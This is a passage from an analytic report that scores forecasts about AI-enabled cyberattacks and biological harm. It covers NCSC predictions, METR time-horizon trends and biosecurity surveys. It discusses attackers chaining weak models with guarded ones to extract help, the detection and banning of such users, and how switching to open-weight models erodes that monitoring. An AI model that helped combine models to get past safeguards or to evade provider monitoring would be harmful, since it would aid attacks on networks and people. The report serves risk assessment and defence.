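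None of the reports compares the same person with and without AI, so none measures how much AI increases a person's ability. The Zero Energy test suggests that a novice could gain a great deal, because the models needed no expert decisions after the start. To repeat the result, a novice would need a comparably strong model that didn't refuse, a way into a real network, and some luck in avoiding its defenders.

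## What has been forecast, and what would change the forecasts

Several organisations have made forecasts relevant to when a novice might repeat the Zero Energy result in a real attack, and to how much skill attackers will still need. A forecast is easy to check if it names an event, a date and a probability. Most forecasts about AI misuse omit at least one of these, so scoring them takes some judgement.

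In 2024, Jones and colleagues predicted that running the weak model as an agent that repeatedly calls the strong one, or training it by trial and error to exploit the strong one, "will likely enable further misuse". They gave no date or number, so the prediction would be hard to prove wrong. Later work supports part of it. The small model that Brown and colleagues trained to split questions got more help from guarded models such as o3, but it learned by imitation, not trial and error. The Conductor learned by trial and error, but only on harmless problems.

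Jones and colleagues also expected the risk from combining models to keep growing as both models improved. Attackers now succeed more often, but the guarded model doesn't always help them more. In Brown and colleagues' test, the strongest open-weight attacker gained nothing from GPT-5.

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues predicted that scaffolds would make far more autonomous cyberattacks possible. Google reported an automated attack five months later. Guru and colleagues also expected that using AI inside victims' networks, which then distinguished the riskiest attackers, would become common if the trend continued. They have not yet published figures that would test this.

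### What British officials expected by 2027

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses a fixed scale of probability terms, which makes its forecasts easier to score. In January 2024 it judged that more advanced uses of AI in cyberattacks were unlikely before 2025. That forecast held, since the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign came in September 2025.

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, makes more detailed predictions.

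| Prediction | NCSC's confidence | Events up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More kinds of attacker gain access to AI-enabled hacking | Highly likely | Correct: students and a lone activist ran large operations |
| Attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws even sooner | Almost certain | Probably correct: agents now build attacks from new fixes |
| AI mainly improves existing methods of attack | Highly likely | Mostly correct |
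| In the near term, only highly capable states use AI's full potential in advanced attacks | No probability given | Doubtful: criminals also ran operations with many agents |
| Someone develops fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish | Unlikely | Depends on what counts as "advanced" |
| Skilled attackers have to stay involved | No probability given | True of most recorded attacks, but not all |

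The NCSC forecast that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027". Google's case was automated from start to finish, but it used published fixes to attack whichever websites were vulnerable, so it probably wasn't advanced in the NCSC's sense. GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on Zero Energy was advanced and needed no help, but it took place in a test with no defenders. Someone could reasonably argue that the test counts against the forecast, because the NCSC wrote about the development of such attacks, not their use by criminals.

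Even if it does count, one such event doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because events a forecaster calls unlikely should sometimes happen. The NCSC has a stronger term, "remote chance", for events it considers very improbable. It was less careful in the next sentence, "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop", which gives no probability. This prediction is the closest to the recomposition bottleneck, and it already looks too strong, though the NCSC did warn in the same document that technical surprise was likely.

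### Extrapolating from the length of tasks

Many forecasts of what agents will do next start from a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first times skilled people on software, machine learning and security tasks. It then has a model attempt each task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the time a person needs. The curve has the form

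P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where *t* is the person's time, *h* is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. METR's earlier finding that models complete tasks 80% of the time only if they are four to six times shorter implies a β of roughly 0.86. A model with a 40-hour horizon would then complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time and three-hour tasks 90% of the time, but it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The last figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report horizons at 99% because it would need many more tasks to measure them.

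METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about twice as fast as the seven-month doubling time reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which had already noted a possible acceleration since 2024.

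A working month is about 160 hours, or two doublings from a 40-hour week. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling, they would reach month-long tasks around the end of June 2027 at the recent pace and in January 2028 at the older one. Going from completing week-long tasks half the time to completing them 80% of the time would take about seven to nine months at the recent pace.

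In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. The November figure of a working week is near the top of that range. The best model in January managed about five hours, but by March a newer one had reached about 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) therefore describes the January forecast as much too conservative. Cotra also points out how uncertain the 12-hour estimate was, with a plausible range from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it has since added longer ones.

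The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the completion times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people usually differ from each other, the horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At the recent pace, an error of that size would move the date of any milestone by only about four months.

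Doubling the length of a task doesn't always make it harder by the same amount, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. Part of the early growth in horizons was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. Current models are well past that range, so this is not a reason to expect the trend to slow.

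### What task length reveals about integration

METR's measure reflects some of the skill needed for recomposition. METR doesn't count a job as long if someone could divide it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, and recomposition requires both.

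But in METR's original tests, agents received clear instructions for self-contained tasks that a program could score. An attacker's orchestrator may have to decide what a finished result should contain, then build it from the replies of workers that don't know the purpose. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. METR also compares models with people who are new to a project, so a task it counts as a week long might take an experienced insider much less time.

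Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar growth but very different lengths in other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A week-long horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of how long a laboratory project a model could manage.

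Results from real work are a reason to be cautious about forecasts, even within software. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegated to them. They failed about three-quarters of the complex programming tasks related to running models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with time horizons extrapolated from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

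By Naam's numbers, agents inside OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes. They still succeed nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours, so reliability apparently depends less on task length in real work than in METR's tests. The agents fail many short tasks for other reasons, such as missing context or an unclear goal. Part of the gap between these results and METR's may also be misleading, because employees can delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible, while people have completed most of METR's tasks. Even so, an attacker's unfamiliar project is probably more like the work inside these companies than like a benchmark.

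METR's new tests include work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates the best recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in work that requires judgement to remain hard to establish.

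### Forecasts of biological harm

Forecasts about physical harm concern much rarer events, which depend on more than a model's ability. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It also asked 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers under several conditions.

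| Condition | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. The experts' risk estimates are too inconsistent to conclude from this that the annual risk is now 1.5%. Their median estimate was slightly lower for a world in which half of non-experts can make a virus than for one in which a model passes a written test, although the first should be far more dangerous.

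A later survey gives another reason for doubt. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 forecasters after o3 had matched the virologists. They asked about a slightly broader event, which included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, and the median was still 0.3%. The two surveys questioned different groups, and some forecasters may not have known about o3's result. But if passing the test raised the risk fivefold, the later median should probably have been higher. The forecasts also varied widely, with a quarter at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more.

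Parry and colleagues also had the forecasters predict the results of the laboratory trial with novices. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with language models to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%. Experts had greatly underestimated how soon a model would do well on a written troubleshooting test, and then overestimated how much models would help people in the laboratory. Forecasters who treat written tests as a measure of practical help will probably overestimate that help again.

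Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 9 raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's answers, so the agreement isn't strong evidence that they were right.

The forecasters expect 7% of the group with models to succeed in a repeat of the trial using 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. In a trial of the same size, that would be about five people and then eight or nine, compared with four in 2025. If a repeat found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the annual outbreak risk at 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would therefore only roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker would still face other obstacles.

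### How much expertise attackers will still need

People who expect orchestration to make expertise unnecessary can point out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI on work that is easy to check. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year, so a weakness in AI agents that protects people today may be gone by the next forecast. Training a human expert also takes years, while anyone can copy a good scaffold or run an open-weight model.

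On this view, judgement is simply the next skill to improve. OpenAI's targets assume something similar. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company both set the first goal and judged whether it had been met, and its agents' 46% success rate on much shorter tasks shows that being able to do such work doesn't mean doing it reliably. OpenAI also says that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

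Others argue that automating integration only moves the bottleneck. An attacker with a perfect plan may still have no way into a particular network, no suitable laboratory or no supplier willing to sell the materials. Better orchestration does little to help with these obstacles, with slow experiments or with plans that nobody can test in advance. The attacker may also still need someone experienced to notice when a convincing result is wrong.

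*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how the physical barrier might weaken. It says agents may increasingly coordinate specialised biological tools throughout a project, from scientific reasoning and planning to automated laboratory work and repeated improvement. This could make dangerous abilities accessible to more people. The paper gives no date or probability for this.

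The disagreement is mostly about whether skills that models learn on tasks with checkable results carry over to tasks without them. So far they seem to carry over slowly. The slow carry-over matters little for an attacker who wants to break into any vulnerable website, because the attacker can tell whether the attack worked. Further progress will probably remove most of the remaining need for expertise in such attacks. Attacks on a chosen, well-defended organisation will probably need skilled people for longer. For biological harm, the evidence that models can replace practical skill is still weak, and forecasters expect only slow change. They might be wrong again, since their forecasts were about people following a chatbot's advice, not agents running an automated laboratory.

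### Monitoring as part of the forecast

How many attacks succeed depends on both the attackers' ability and whether providers detect and ban them. Automated attacks generate many requests, which helps the provider detect them. Brown and colleagues tested whether a detector works better when it judges the most suspicious requests in a user's history together instead of one at a time.

Brown and colleagues measured this with the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With Llama-3-70B as the detector, using the history raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. A smaller model that they had trained specially for the job improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on a detector that can interpret many requests at once.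 The method works only if the provider can link the requests to one actor, and attackers who adapted to the detector could still cause many more false alarms.

A detector with an AUC of 0.86 can still flag mostly innocent users when attackers are rare. Suppose that suspicion scores for attackers and for innocent users follow bell curves of equal width, and that the provider is willing to flag 1% of innocent users. The detector would then catch about 21% of attackers, up from 6% at an AUC of 0.71. Among a million users with 100 attackers, it would flag about 21 attackers and 10,000 innocent people. A flag would therefore justify a closer look but not a ban.

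Providers can also look for long autonomous runs, changes of plan that the AI makes itself, and the use of outside tools. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is developing ways to detect these signs. Anthropic already blocks some prohibited activity in real time on its most capable models, and uses a verification programme for higher-risk requests that defenders could also make.

Monitoring also makes retrying less effective. In the earlier example, a process that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. If the provider has a 15% chance of stopping the attacker for good after each failed run, that chance falls to 61%.

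But an attacker whom one provider bans may continue with an open-weight model. Let *m* be the chance that the provider stops the attacker, *s*_g the chance of success with the guarded model if it doesn't, and *s*_o the chance of success with an open-weight model after a ban. Then

P(success) = (1 − *m*) × *s*_g + *m* × *s*_o

and monitoring reduces the attacker's chance by *m* × (*s*_g − *s*_o). With *m* at 0.7 and *s*_g at 0.6, monitoring lowers the chance of success by 21 percentage points if the open-weight model succeeds 30% of the time, but by only 3.5 points if it succeeds 55% of the time. A forecast that treats monitoring as a fixed protection will be too optimistic if open-weight models catch up.

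The 0.4% figure for biological risk has the same problem. The experts gave it assuming that governments required the most capable models to stay closed and suppliers of genetic material to screen customers and orders. Developers still release capable open-weight models, so the lower figure doesn't describe the present situation.

### Observations that would change the forecasts

The table lists results that should change a forecaster's mind about how much human skill attackers need. The thresholds are rough, and some of the tests don't exist yet.

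| Observation | Ability involved | Less human skill needed if | More human skill needed if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models attempt a network as hard as Zero Energy | Integrating discoveries over many hours | One succeeds repeatedly by mid-2027 | None succeeds by the end of 2027 |
| Models attack a test network with active defenders | Changing plans under pressure | They usually succeed unaided | Defenders stop most attempts |
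| A model, a novice and an expert receive the same fragments | Integration | The model's results work as often as the expert's | They work no more often than the novice's |
| Companies measure delegated work of several hours | Reliability on messy tasks | Success passes 80% | It stays near one half |
| Experts review open-ended work | Judgement without an answer key | They accept most of it unchanged | Ratings stall while benchmark scores rise |
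| Researchers repeat the novice laboratory trial | Guiding physical work | A quarter or more succeed with models, and few without | Models again make little difference |

The mid-2027 date assumes that open-weight models trail closed models by the usual four to seven months. If they take much longer, they are probably further behind in sustained integration than their scores on short tasks suggest.

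A repeat of the laboratory trial would be informative only if the effect were large or the trial had many more participants, because chance could easily produce or hide the small rise that forecasters expect. A trial in which an agent directs automated equipment would test something different from one in which novices do the work by hand, so forecasters should keep the two results separate.

Reports of real attacks could also shift the forecasts. An automated break-in at a specific, well-defended organisation would be much stronger evidence than another thousand attacks on whichever websites are vulnerable. A well-documented case of a true novice completing a complex attack would be stronger still. If attackers keep hiring skilled people even as their agents improve, that would suggest the agents still can't do part of the job.
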